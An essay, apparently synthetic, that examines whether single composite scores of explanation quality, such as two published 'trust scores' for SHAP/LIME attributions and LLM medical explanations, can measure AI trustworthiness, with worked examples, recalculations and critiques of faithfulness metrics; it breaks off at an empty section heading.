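# Can a single interpretability score capture trustworthiness? Objections from the explainable-AI literature

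## What an explanation score measures and what trust requires

Explainable AI is machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Many of the most accurate models are opaque, so even specialists struggle to follow how they get from input to output. The usual remedy is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterward without changing the model. There are many such methods and many ways to grade them. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) identified more than 400 metrics for explanations in 362 sources and reduced them to 41 groups. Some researchers combine several metrics into a *composite score*, usually a weighted average, and offer it as a measure of trust. Whether such a score can measure trust depends on what its component metrics measure and what trust requires.

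### A refused loan

In an invented example, a bank's model scores loan applications out of 100 and approves those that reach 60. The average applicant scores 65. One applicant scores 49, and the bank turns her down. It explains that her debt payments, at 48 per cent of her income, took 18 points off her score, her slightly below-average income took off another 2, and her eight years in the same job added 4. This explanation is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output.

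SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, guarantees that the numbers add up from 65 to 49. It starts from the model's average output, called the base value, then adds the facts about the applicant one at a time and records how far each moves the expected output. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution of feature *i* is *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − E[*x*ᵢ]), its weight times the difference between this applicant's value and the average. If the bank's model deducts one point per percentage point of debt, and the average applicant's debt is 30 per cent, then debt of 48 per cent gets an attribution of −18 points. With other models, the order in which features are added matters. Suppose the model deducts ten points for high debt and low income together, and nothing for either alone. Starting from an applicant with neither,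 debt gets all ten points if it is added after income and none if it is added before. SHAP averages over all the orders, so each feature gets five. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of representing missing features, SHAP is the only additive attribution that meets three conditions: the attributions sum to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature whose contribution grows or stays the same when the model changes does not lose attribution. However, exact values take a lot of computation, and common approximations assume that the features are independent, which debt and income rarely are.

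LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of the input, runs each through the model, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the real model *f* in the neighbourhood π, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as too many features. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. They only need to hold near the original input, so *g* may be quite wrong for an applicant with a different history. The coefficients also have some sampling error because the altered copies are random samples. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method was fairly robust to this, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the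 uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on judging an explanation, such as the refused applicant's, separately on two properties. *Faithfulness* (some papers call it fidelity) is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find it, faithful or not.

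An explanation can become false without becoming less convincing. The bank could keep its explanation word for word but replace its model with one that ignores debt and scores people by postcode. If the new model also gave this applicant 49, the explanation would be false, but she would find it just as convincing because nothing she can see would have changed. Any score based on asking people how convincing they find the explanation would also stay the same.

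Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify a model's output. It learns to write the kind of explanation people write, but nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the model's reasoning. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone able to judge would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are convincing but wrong, such as when a judge relies on an explanation of a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend.

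Researchers therefore mostly test faithfulness by computation. One common test is *ablation*, which removes or replaces input features and measures how far the output moves. Replacing the debt figure in the refused application with the average raises the score from 49 to 67, enough for a loan, while doing the same with income raises it only to 51. The attribution ranked debt far above income, so it passes this test. Another test measures *robustness*, or stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If a trivial rise in the applicant's income turned debt from the main reason into a minor one while the score barely moved, the explanation would be suspect.

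Both tests rest on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identify. Ablation of this kind assumes that features contribute independently of one another. Robustness assumes that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Even where that holds, the robustness test is better at exposing bad explanations than at certifying good ones, because a method that gave every applicant the same three numbers would be perfectly robust. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg regard strict faithfulness as a "unicorn". They want a graded notion instead, on which an explanation can be faithful enough for some model, task or region of inputs. This leaves room for scores, provided someone specifies the purpose for which an explanation must be faithful enough.

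### Tests with people and tests without

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, loan officers might handle applications with and without the explanations while the researcher counts the model errors they catch. A *human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task. Lay volunteers might see an application and its explanation and try to predict the model's output. A *functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. Instead, a computer scores the explanations using a formal definition that stands in for their quality.

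Ablation and robustness tests are functionally-grounded evaluations, so a researcher can repeat them at will without volunteers or ethics approval. They produce a *proxy score*, an automatically computed number used in place of the quality one wants to know. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies, but consider them most appropriate once studies with people have validated the type of model or explanation in question, and possibly also when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical. They list the question of which proxies suit which real applications as an open problem.

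Few papers on explainable AI report testing their methods on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned human testing in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had tested their method on people. A keyword search will have missed some studies, but Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share only to 7 per cent. In many of those 128, researchers only asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable, or whether they preferred its explanation to an obviously worse one. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys of explanation metrics and found the same tilt towards tests without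 people.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on a system. *Trustworthiness* is the property of a system that justifies relying on it for a given purpose. Either can exist without the other.

Whether a model is trustworthy depends on the purpose, which *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) expresses as a contract. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The loan officer wants a model that identifies people who will default. The applicant wants one that does not refuse her a loan she deserves, or treat her worse because of her race. A model might keep one of these contracts and break another, so we can't say how trustworthy it is without specifying the contract. This already makes it difficult to capture trustworthiness in a single number.

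Trust is *warranted*, on this account, when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose loan officers trust the bank's model because its screens look expensive. A rich developer may produce both polished screens and a good model, so their trust may turn out to be safe, but it is still unwarranted because it would persist if the model got worse. Researchers could test for this by measuring people's trust, handicapping the model or replacing it with a perfect one, and measuring again. The amount by which trust changes, not its level alone, indicates how much of it was warranted.

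In practice, warranted trust should lead to *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, use the term "appropriate trust" for much the same thing, and observe that complete trust suits only a model that is always right. They looked for a threshold above which appropriate trust counts as sufficient, but found none in the fifteen surveys they reviewed.

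### Three links from a score to justified reliance

An inference from a high explanation score to a system that deserves reliance needs three links:

1. The score tracks the model: it goes up when the explanation is more faithful and not for some other reason.
2. The explanation gives the person what they need to know for the decision in front of them.
3. The person's resulting trust matches the system's merit.

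Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right on 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing, which seems like a reason to trust it. LIME's explanation then showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", a part of the message header that appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class. Anyone who sees this will rightly trust the classifier less. This is the best sort of case for explanations, but the reader's judgement depends largely on already knowing that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, and no explanation score includes that knowledge.

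A faithful explanation is not enough to give a person warranted trust in a model. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues note that an explanation can be accurate and easy to follow and still miss what the user cares about. A layperson who doesn't know what sound reasoning about a case looks like gains no warranted trust from seeing the model's reasoning, however simple the model is.

An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text model whose explanations highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they follow the model more often when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlighting never reflects how the model decides. A loan officer who only wanted to know when to overrule the model could make good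 use of such a system, but it would not tell an applicant why the bank refused her. A test of one link therefore cannot replace a test of the others.

### When the number and its name part company

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, so they ask whether a measurement has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this idea to debates about fair algorithms. One of its examples is the British benefits system, which calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a month that began on the date of the claim. If someone's monthly pay of £1,000 arrived on 30 March and again on 29 April, within the same assessment month, the system added the payments correctly but treated the £2,000 total as monthly income and reduced the person's benefits.

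*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats two checks as central to construct validity, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to. Different measurements of the same quality should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that quality from others (discriminant validity). So two faithfulness scores ought to rank the same explanations in roughly the same order, and neither ought to rise merely because an explanation is short. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), following Jacobs and Wallach, adds predictive validity, which for a trust score would mean that loan officers who see higher-scoring explanations go on to make better loans. Researchers often skip such checks. In the neighbouring field of language model evaluation, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks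 and found that only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

A valid score also tends to become less useful as a measure once people aim at it, a problem known as *Goodhart's law*. Gipiškis and Kurasova, who use the term "gaming risk", describe how this might happen to the deletion test, a form of ablation that blanks out the top-rated features one after another and tracks the fall in the model's confidence. An explanation method could raise its score without giving better explanations by choosing features whose removal makes the input look so unnatural that the model's confidence collapses, whether or not the original decision depended on them. They present this as a possibility rather than an observed case, and ask anyone who proposes a metric to state how it could be gamed.

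Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, think explainable AI is unlikely to have "a single prescriptive evaluation formula". They argue that an explanation system has technical parts, which extract information from the model, and social parts, which present it to people, and that the two need different tests. Results from user studies also tend not to carry over to other audiences and tasks. Sokol and Vogt propose testing the parts separately, then in combination, then as a whole in the setting where people will use the system, much as software engineers test a program.

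Sokol and Vogt keep the parts separate because a correct but ineffective explanation wastes effort, while an effective but incorrect one is dangerous. People may come to trust a model simply because they were given an explanation, regardless of its content. A score that averages correctness and effectiveness can be the same for both explanations. Their argument rests on a review of the literature, not a proof, and their scheme still has a use for computed scores. For example, if a bank had already established that its loan officers understand and use a certain type of explanation well, it could reasonably compare new methods of producing that type by computation alone.

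## Two published trust scores and what their formulas reward

An auditor who has to approve the bank's loan explanations needs a standard to measure them against. In *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) point out that without agreed metrics any explanation is acceptable, because nobody can say how far it falls short. They want standard metrics so that researchers can compare explanation methods fairly and companies can show that they comply with laws such as the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 13 sets transparency requirements for high-risk systems. At present, whoever runs the tests also chooses the metrics and their settings, and can pick ones that favour a particular method.

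Researchers at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, came to similar conclusions. According to *Explainability in Focus* by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, the participants wanted consistent metrics and wanted researchers to check an explanation's fidelity and stability computationally before testing it on users.

Neither Seth and Sankarapu nor Stumpf and colleagues argue for one combined number. Seth and Sankarapu answer critics who find universal metrics unrealistic by proposing a common core, including fidelity and robustness, plus metrics for each industry and expert judgement. Stumpf and colleagues think the criteria depend on the use. In their view, an auditor needs faithful, stable explanations that cover many cases, and doesn't need figures on how well people perform with the system. In a hospital, they would measure whether nurses pick the right patient for an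 intensive-care bed. The case for combining the metrics is mostly practical, because someone who has to choose one explanation method can't act on two metrics that rank the methods differently.

A single number can work when there is a right answer to check it against. Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023), in *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*, scored an image-recognition model's detections of people by how much each one overlapped with a face, palm or legs found by separate detectors. They could then check whether the high-scoring detections were people. Selecting detections by this score rather than by the model's confidence alone improved precision by about 20 per cent. The papers that introduce the next two scores report no comparable check.

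### Robustness plus fidelity

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues propose a Trust Score for feature attributions in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026). In earlier work on food security in Madagascar, they had noticed that SHAP and LIME often gave different explanations for nearly identical inputs. Their new study uses 253 records from the country's 23 regions. Each record has 83 features, such as rainfall, rice production and market prices, and the models sort it into one of four levels of chronic malnutrition.

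They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct the errors of the earlier trees, and a neural network. They explained each model with both SHAP and LIME, which gave six pairs of model and explainer. All three models had an AUC above 0.99 on the test records. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

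The score for a record *x* is

*T*(*x*) = α*R*(*x*) + β*F*(*x*), with α + β = 1,

where *R* is robustness, *F* is fidelity, and both weights are 0.5 unless the user changes them. The score for a whole dataset is the average over its records.

To get *R*, the auditor adds a little random noise to the record, explains it again, and repeats this ten times. The auditor then rescales each explanation so that its list of importances sums to 1. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how far apart two such lists, *p* and *q*, are. It is the average of two sums, Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) and Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ), where *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2 is the midpoint of the lists. The divergence is 0 for identical lists and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for lists with no feature in common. *R* is one minus the average divergence.

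In the bank's explanation of the refused loan, ignoring the signs, debt had 75 per cent of the importance, years in the job 17 per cent and income 8 per cent. Suppose a little noise cut debt to 25 per cent and raised income to 58 per cent, making income the main reason. The divergence would be about 0.25, and *R* would still be about 0.75.

Fidelity is an ablation test. The auditor replaces the *k* features that the explainer ranked highest with their average values, giving an altered record *x*ₖ, and computes

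*F*ₖ(*x*) = 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ₖ)| / |*f*(*x*)|,

where *f* is the model's output. (The published version adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *F* is the average over five values of *k*: 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82.

For the random forest with SHAP, the five published values are 0.858, 0.820, 0.792, 0.762 and 0.757, which average 0.798. Averaging that with the robustness of 0.902 gives 0.850, the Trust Score in the paper.

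### A fidelity term that points the wrong way

Ralinirina and colleagues write that a fidelity near 1 means removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction. Their formula gives the opposite, because if removing those features changes nothing, the fraction is zero and *F* is 1.

In the loan example, replacing debt with its average changed the applicant's score by 37 per cent, so an explanation that correctly put debt first would get an *F*₁ of 0.63. Replacing income changed the score by only 4 per cent, so an explanation that wrongly put income first would get 0.96. Stumpf and colleagues give the usual interpretation, that a change in the output counts in the explanation's favour.

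The results suggest that the formula is not a misprint. For the random forest with SHAP, *F* falls from 0.858 with three features removed to 0.757 with 82 removed. If a high value meant a large shift, removing three features would disturb the model more than removing nearly all of them. Under the printed formula, the output shifts by 14 per cent and then by 24 per cent, as one would expect. Ralinirina and colleagues also treat a high *F* as a small shift in one place, where they warn that a very confident model will hardly react to ablation, which pushes *F* towards 1.

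The mistake matters most for the neural network. LIME's top three features get an *F*₃ of 0.984, which Ralinirina and colleagues take as a sign that these features are important to the network. But by their formula, this score means that removing the three features changed the output by only 1.6 per cent. Removing SHAP's top three changed the same network's output by 16.1 per cent, about ten times as much, yet SHAP got a lower fidelity score of 0.839.

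Replacing *F* with 1 − *F* would make the term match its description. The fidelity averages and the last column below were calculated for this report from the paper's published tables, with equal weights.

| Model and explainer | *R* | Average *F* | Published *T* | *T* with 1 − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.552 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 0.885 | 0.812 | 0.427 |
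| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 | 0.679 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.700 | 0.813 | 0.756 | 0.443 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.729 | 0.465 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.518 |

Compared with the published ranking, XGBoost with SHAP rises from third place to first, XGBoost with LIME rises from last to third, and the neural network with LIME falls from second to last.

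One of the paper's main findings also disappears. Ralinirina and colleagues trained a second version of each model with *regularisation*, which restricts a model so that it memorises less of its training data, and report that this raised the Trust Score of all six pairs. With 1 − *F*, three of the six scores fall and the other three hardly move. (This is again arithmetic on the published figures, and for the regularised models with LIME it means working back from the Trust Score to the robustness.)

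### Empty explanations and a missing term

The score is still flawed after the direction of *F* is corrected, because it can reward the new winner, XGBoost with SHAP, for empty explanations. For some records on which XGBoost was almost certain, SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero. The divergence is undefined for a list of zeros, so Ralinirina and colleagues added 10⁻¹⁰ to every entry. After rescaling, an empty explanation gives all 83 features equal shares. If the explanation is still empty after the noise is added, the two lists are identical and *R* is a perfect 1. XGBoost with SHAP has the highest robustness of any pair, 0.978, and its empty explanations can only have raised that figure.

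Ralinirina and colleagues call this a finding, not a bug, because their framework detected that the explanations had become uninformative. That is partly fair, since they would not have noticed without running the audit. But they noticed because a calculation failed, and once they had fixed it, only an asterisk beside the score indicated a problem.

XGBoost's fidelity is also odd, because it stays at about 0.62 whether three features are removed or 82, and whichever explainer chose them. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence and conclude that the metric no longer distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. The published averages are also consistent with XGBoost relying on very few features and both explainers having found them. In that case, removing three features would change the output as much as removing nearly all of them, and the constant fidelity would be evidence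 that the explainers chose well.

The Trust Score also has no term for the model's accuracy. Regularisation reduced the neural network's AUC from 0.999 to 0.888, yet its Trust Score rose from 0.729 to 0.807 with SHAP and from 0.812 to 0.835 with LIME. A score for explanations can leave out accuracy as long as nobody takes it for a measure of whether to trust the model, but the name "Trust Score" makes that mistake more likely.

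### Choosing the weights

In a weighted average, a high value on one component makes up for a low value on the other, at a rate the weights determine. Even with *F* as printed, the choice of α determines which of the six pairs scores highest. Calculating the scores from the published values puts the random forest with SHAP first only when α is between about 0.35 and 0.70. The neural network with LIME scores highest below that range, and XGBoost with SHAP scores highest above it.

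Ralinirina and colleagues suggest setting α above 0.5 when the explanations are for non-technical staff, who need stability, and β above 0.5 when a regulator needs to know what the model really does. A regulator who followed this advice and set β at 0.7 would choose the neural network with LIME, even though the top three features LIME identifies barely affect the network's output. A field office that set α at 0.75 would choose XGBoost with SHAP and would receive some empty explanations.

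Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge many of the score's limits. They accept that one number loses nuance, that no set of weights is correct in every case, and that users should treat the score with caution when a model is overfitted, meaning it has memorised its training data. Stumpf and colleagues likewise assume that a model shows no signs of overfitting before they discuss testing its explanations. The dataset is small, and only three of its records belong to the best-nourished class. Random noise also represents real changes poorly, since a drought does not disturb rainfall at random. In defence of the score, Ralinirina and colleagues argue that explicit weights at least make the trade-off visible. They also publish the components alongside the total, and a reader who has only the total, such as 0.812, cannot discover any of these problems.

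### Plausibility and faithfulness in one score

In *LExT* (short for Language Explanation Trustworthiness), Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) score the explanations that language models write for their own answers. They tested six small models, three of them fine-tuned on medical text, on two sets of medical questions that come with reference explanations from experts. QPain describes patients and asks about pain treatment, while PubMedQA asks about biomedical research.

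LExT combines a plausibility score with a faithfulness score. The plausibility score involves no human judges. Half of it is *correctness*, which is mainly the similarity between the model's explanation and an expert's, computed from numerical representations of the two texts. In the paper's examples, a blank explanation still scored 0.31 on similarity, and a string of nonsense scored 0.88. Shailya and colleagues therefore multiply the similarity by a weight, which is the share of medical terms in the model's explanation that also occur in the expert's, raised to the power 0.2. The nonsense contained no medical terms, so its score dropped to zero. But an explanation with only one matching term in ten still keeps 63 per cent of its similarity score.

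The other half of plausibility is *consistency*, which is one minus the variance of the similarity scores when the model answers the same question five times, or answers three paraphrases of it. Numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a large variance, so consistency is always fairly high. In one example, similarity fell from 0.87 on the first attempt to 0.32 on the fifth, which was gibberish. If the three attempts in between had also scored 0.87, consistency would still have been about 0.95. All six models had a consistency of at least 0.96 on both datasets. This adds almost 0.5 to every model's plausibility, so Phi-3.5 has a plausibility of 0.634 on PubMedQA even though its correctness is only 0.269.

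Faithfulness has three tests:

- **Question answering:** A larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the model under test judges whether the explanation answers them.
- **Counterfactual stability:** The larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer. The model under test gets full marks if it then changes its answer, half marks if it gives no meaningful response, and none if it keeps its answer.
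- **Contextual faithfulness:** The model names five keywords that matter for its answer. If it admits that it can't answer once all five are gone, the researchers delete them one at a time, and the score is the share of "Unknown" responses.

These tests measure how a model reacts to altered text, which is only indirect evidence of how it reached its original answer. A model that changes its answer might have relied on the explanation, or it might follow whatever it last read. The third test also favours models that answer "Unknown" regardless of the text. Meditron, one of the medical models, has the second-best contextual faithfulness on QPain (0.589), which Shailya and colleagues attribute to its habit of answering "Unknown" by default.

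The published faithfulness scores do not quite match their description either. Each is supposed to be the average of three tests, but by arithmetic on the published tables, 11 of the 12 scores average only the second and third, omitting the question-answering test. The exception, Meditron on QPain, fits neither calculation. Including the missing test would reverse one of the paper's comparisons. Shailya and colleagues report that the general-purpose models Llama 3 and Gemma outperform medical models such as MMed-Llama3. On PubMedQA, Llama 3 leads MMed-Llama3 by 0.534 to 0.518, but with all three tests in the average, Llama 3 trails by 0.520 to 0.549.

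### A penalty for imbalance

With *p* for plausibility and *q* for faithfulness, the LExT score is

*T* = (*p* + *q*)/2 − (*p* − *q*)² / (2(*p* + *q*)).

The first part is the average of *p* and *q*, and the second is a penalty for disagreement between them. Over a common denominator, the numerator becomes (*p* + *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)², or 4*pq*, and the formula simplifies to 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*). This is the *harmonic mean*, which stays close to the lower of two values.

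An explanation with a plausibility of 0.9 and a faithfulness of 0.3 has an ordinary average of 0.6, and the penalty of 0.15 lowers its score to 0.45. Raising plausibility alone could not lift the score above 0.46. This is an advantage over the Madagascar formula, in which a high component can compensate much more for a low one.

The penalty has a large effect in the published results. Gemma has the highest plausibility on QPain, 0.794, but its faithfulness is only 0.234 and its LExT score is 0.362. On PubMedQA, where its faithfulness is 0.645, it ranks first with a LExT score of 0.690. Llama 3 ranks first on QPain with 0.662, and Meditron is last on both datasets. Plausibility differs so little between the models that ranking them by LExT gives almost the same order as ranking them by faithfulness alone. The order is identical on PubMedQA, and on QPain only Gemma and BioMistral, 0.0003 apart,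 swap places. Faithfulness itself depends heavily on how often a model outputs "Unknown".

The penalty is also symmetrical. A plausibility of 0.3 and a faithfulness of 0.9 gives 0.45 as well, as does 0.45 for both. By design, then, the score cannot distinguish a convincing explanation that misdescribes the model from an accurate one that nobody finds convincing. Sokol and Vogt considered the first far worse, and Shailya and colleagues, whose formula this is, warn that a convincing but unreliable explanation can be worse than none.

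A weighted harmonic mean could correct this by counting faithfulness more heavily, but the right weight depends on the reader. A developer looking for errors in a model can tolerate an awkward explanation if it is accurate, but an accurate explanation doesn't help a patient who can't follow it.

### Drawing the weights from preferences

A defender of single scores can reply that the user should supply the weights. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, offers a way to do this even for users who are unsure what they prefer. He uses this method, *preference sampling*, to compare whole language models on qualities such as privacy, fairness and robustness, but it would work for any set of component scores.

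Steinle compares the method to a hiring manager consulting a panel whose members have different priorities and each recommend one candidate. The computer draws many weightings at random, each a list of positive numbers that sum to 1. For each weighting, it computes every model's weighted total and records the winner. A model's trustworthiness score is the percentage of draws it wins.

The draws come from a *Dirichlet distribution*, whose parameters represent the user's preferences. With three qualities, the parameters [1, 1, 1] make every weighting equally likely, which suits someone with no firm view. Setting them to [5, 3, 3] represents a moderately confident preference for the first quality, and larger numbers represent more confidence.

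Steinle applied this to published test results for language models. One set, TrustLLM, covers 21 models and six qualities. When no quality had priority, GPT-4 won 44.8 per cent of the draws. Doubling the parameter for a single quality on which Llama 2 did well put Llama 2 first with 44.0 per cent, and raising it to ten gave Llama 2 99.3 per cent. A plain average cannot reflect a user's priorities in this way, and neither can a method that discards only the models that another model beats on every quality. In a second set of results, that method left seven of the eight candidates.

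Preference sampling deals with the objection that the weights are arbitrary, because they now come from a named user, who can change them and see what happens. The percentage also has a clear meaning. A score of 45 per cent for the leading model indicates that reasonable people could choose differently.

The score can help someone choose among candidates, but it can't show whether any of them is good enough. The percentages always add up to 100, so even the best of a bad set could get a high one. A model's score can also change because the other candidates have changed. Steinle suspects that GPT-4 did worse in the second set of results partly because GPT-3.5 was also a candidate and took some of its wins. If trustworthiness is defined as keeping a particular contract, adding a rival should make no difference to it. Steinle also acknowledges that the method may penalise a model that often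 comes a close second. Ernie, a Chinese model, had the second-highest average of the 21 in TrustLLM but won 0.0 per cent of the draws when no quality was given priority, while Open Assistant, 17th by the average, won 9.8 per cent.

Steinle describes his tools as "only as effective as the ontologies they model", meaning the lists of qualities and metrics that supply the numbers. The Madagascar scores illustrate this. If every value of α from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the random forest with SHAP scores highest about 35 per cent of the time, the neural network with LIME another 35 per cent, and XGBoost with SHAP 30 per cent, calculated from the published figures, so the winner depends on the weights. If 1 − *F* replaces *F*, XGBoost with SHAP has the highest value on both components and scores highest for every value of α.

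## Faithfulness tests that disagree, and a meaningless heatmap that scores well

Users who supply their own weights, as in Steinle's method, still depend on whoever chose the metrics. Faithfulness alone has many metrics, which can rank the same explanation methods differently, and some give a high score to a meaningless explanation. Researchers developed much of this testing for image classifiers.

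### Deleting and inserting pixels

A feature attribution for an image is usually a *heatmap* showing how important each pixel was to the output. *Class activation mapping* (CAM) methods make the heatmap from grids produced by a neural network's layers. Each grid records where in the image a learned pattern occurs. A CAM method gives each grid *A*ₖ a weight *w*ₖ for its relevance to a class such as "dog", adds up the weighted grids, and sets any negative totals to zero.

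The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists *deletion* and *insertion* among the common tests of such heatmaps. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their importance in the heatmap.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with an uninformative baseline, such as plain grey.
3. Run the altered image through the model and record the probability of the class.
4. Repeat with the next pixels until none are left, and measure the area under the resulting curve.

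Suppose a model gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a dog, and a tester deletes a quarter of the pixels at a time, in the order the heatmap ranks them. The score is the area under the resulting probability curve, and lower is better. If the heatmap ranks the dog's face first, the probability might fall to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, for a score of about 0.23. If it ranks the grass first, the probability might fall to 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0, for a score of about 0.54.

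In the insertion test, the tester instead starts with the baseline image and adds the top-ranked pixels back, so a higher score is better. The two tests can disagree even for a faithful heatmap, because deletion measures which pixels the model needs and insertion measures which are enough. In a photograph of two dogs, for example, either dog may be enough for the model to predict "dog", so removing only one may not change the prediction.

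### Inputs unlike the training data

Both tests treat a fall in probability as a sign of lost information. But a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the image looks unnatural, which is the reason Gipiškis and Kurasova gave.

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, tried to limit this problem when comparing explanation methods for document-processing models. For each candidate baseline, they replaced between 10 and 80 per cent of the features at random and measured how much worse the model performed, then chose the baseline that did the least damage. They reasoned that every baseline removes information, so any extra damage probably comes from the strangeness of the input. This is sensible, but a baseline could also do less damage by leaving some of the information in place, as a light blur would.

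Tabular data has the same problem. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, study models that detect attacks in network traffic. Replacing some of a record's features with averages can produce impossible traffic, such as a connection whose smallest packet is larger than its average packet. They prove that two models that respond identically to valid records will get identical explanations if the explanation method queries only those records. If the method also queries impossible records, the explanations can differ. Faithfulness scores can likewise depend on how a model behaves on inputs it will never receive.

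Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 so that the altered images would be familiar to the model being tested. The tester removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how far its accuracy falls. This takes a lot of computation because each explanation method needs a new model at each level of removal. Comparing 13 methods at five levels would take 65 training runs, even without repeats to average out chance.

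ROAR also tests a different model from the one the heatmap explains. If the bank deleted debt payments from its data and retrained, the new model might get much the same information from applicants' loan balances. Its accuracy would hardly fall, even if the original model had relied on debt payments for most of its decisions.

### How far the tests agree

Tomsett and colleagues, among others, had reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020) that faithfulness metrics disagree. Saifullah and colleagues checked this with 13 explanation methods, four models, eight datasets and nine faithfulness metrics. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two metrics give the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

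Five of the nine metrics, including versions of deletion and insertion, correlated strongly with one another. A sixth, Sensitivity-N, correlated moderately with those five, at around 0.5 to 0.65. A seventh correlated with only one other metric, and weakly. The last two, Monotonicity and Infidelity, did not correlate with any other metric.

Both failures have simple causes. For Monotonicity, the tester adds features back from least to most important. The score is 1 if the output rises at every step and 0 otherwise, so a single small dip makes it 0, and it was 0 most of the time. For Infidelity, the tester adds random noise to the input and compares the change in output with the change the attributions predict. The scores were nearly the same for every method except the two based on attention, the weights a model assigns to parts of its input.

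Saifullah and colleagues think the agreement among the other metrics can increase confidence in their results. However, the five metrics that agree most all replace features with the same baselines and track the output, and two of them come from the same set of calculations. A misleading baseline could therefore distort all five in the same way.

Some metrics also closely resemble the methods they test. *Feature ablation* is an explanation method that replaces each feature with a baseline and uses the change in output as the feature's importance. Faithfulness Estimation makes the same replacements and correlates the changes in output with the importance scores being tested. Feature ablation is therefore almost guaranteed to score well, because the metric repeats its calculation. *Occlusion*, which does much the same with a sliding window of features, has a similar advantage. These two methods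 did considerably better than the rest on this metric, and Saifullah and colleagues judged occlusion the most faithful method overall.

Three of the methods that performed most consistently across the metrics gave conflicting results about whether one of the models, LayoutLMv3, relies mainly on a page's text or its appearance. The model processes both the text of a page and an image of it. Saifullah and colleagues had it sort scanned documents by type, then counted how many of the top tenth of features in each explanation came from the image. The share was 59 per cent with occlusion, 83 per cent with raw attention and only 18 per cent with *integrated gradients*, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the input.

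### Changing what the explainer queries

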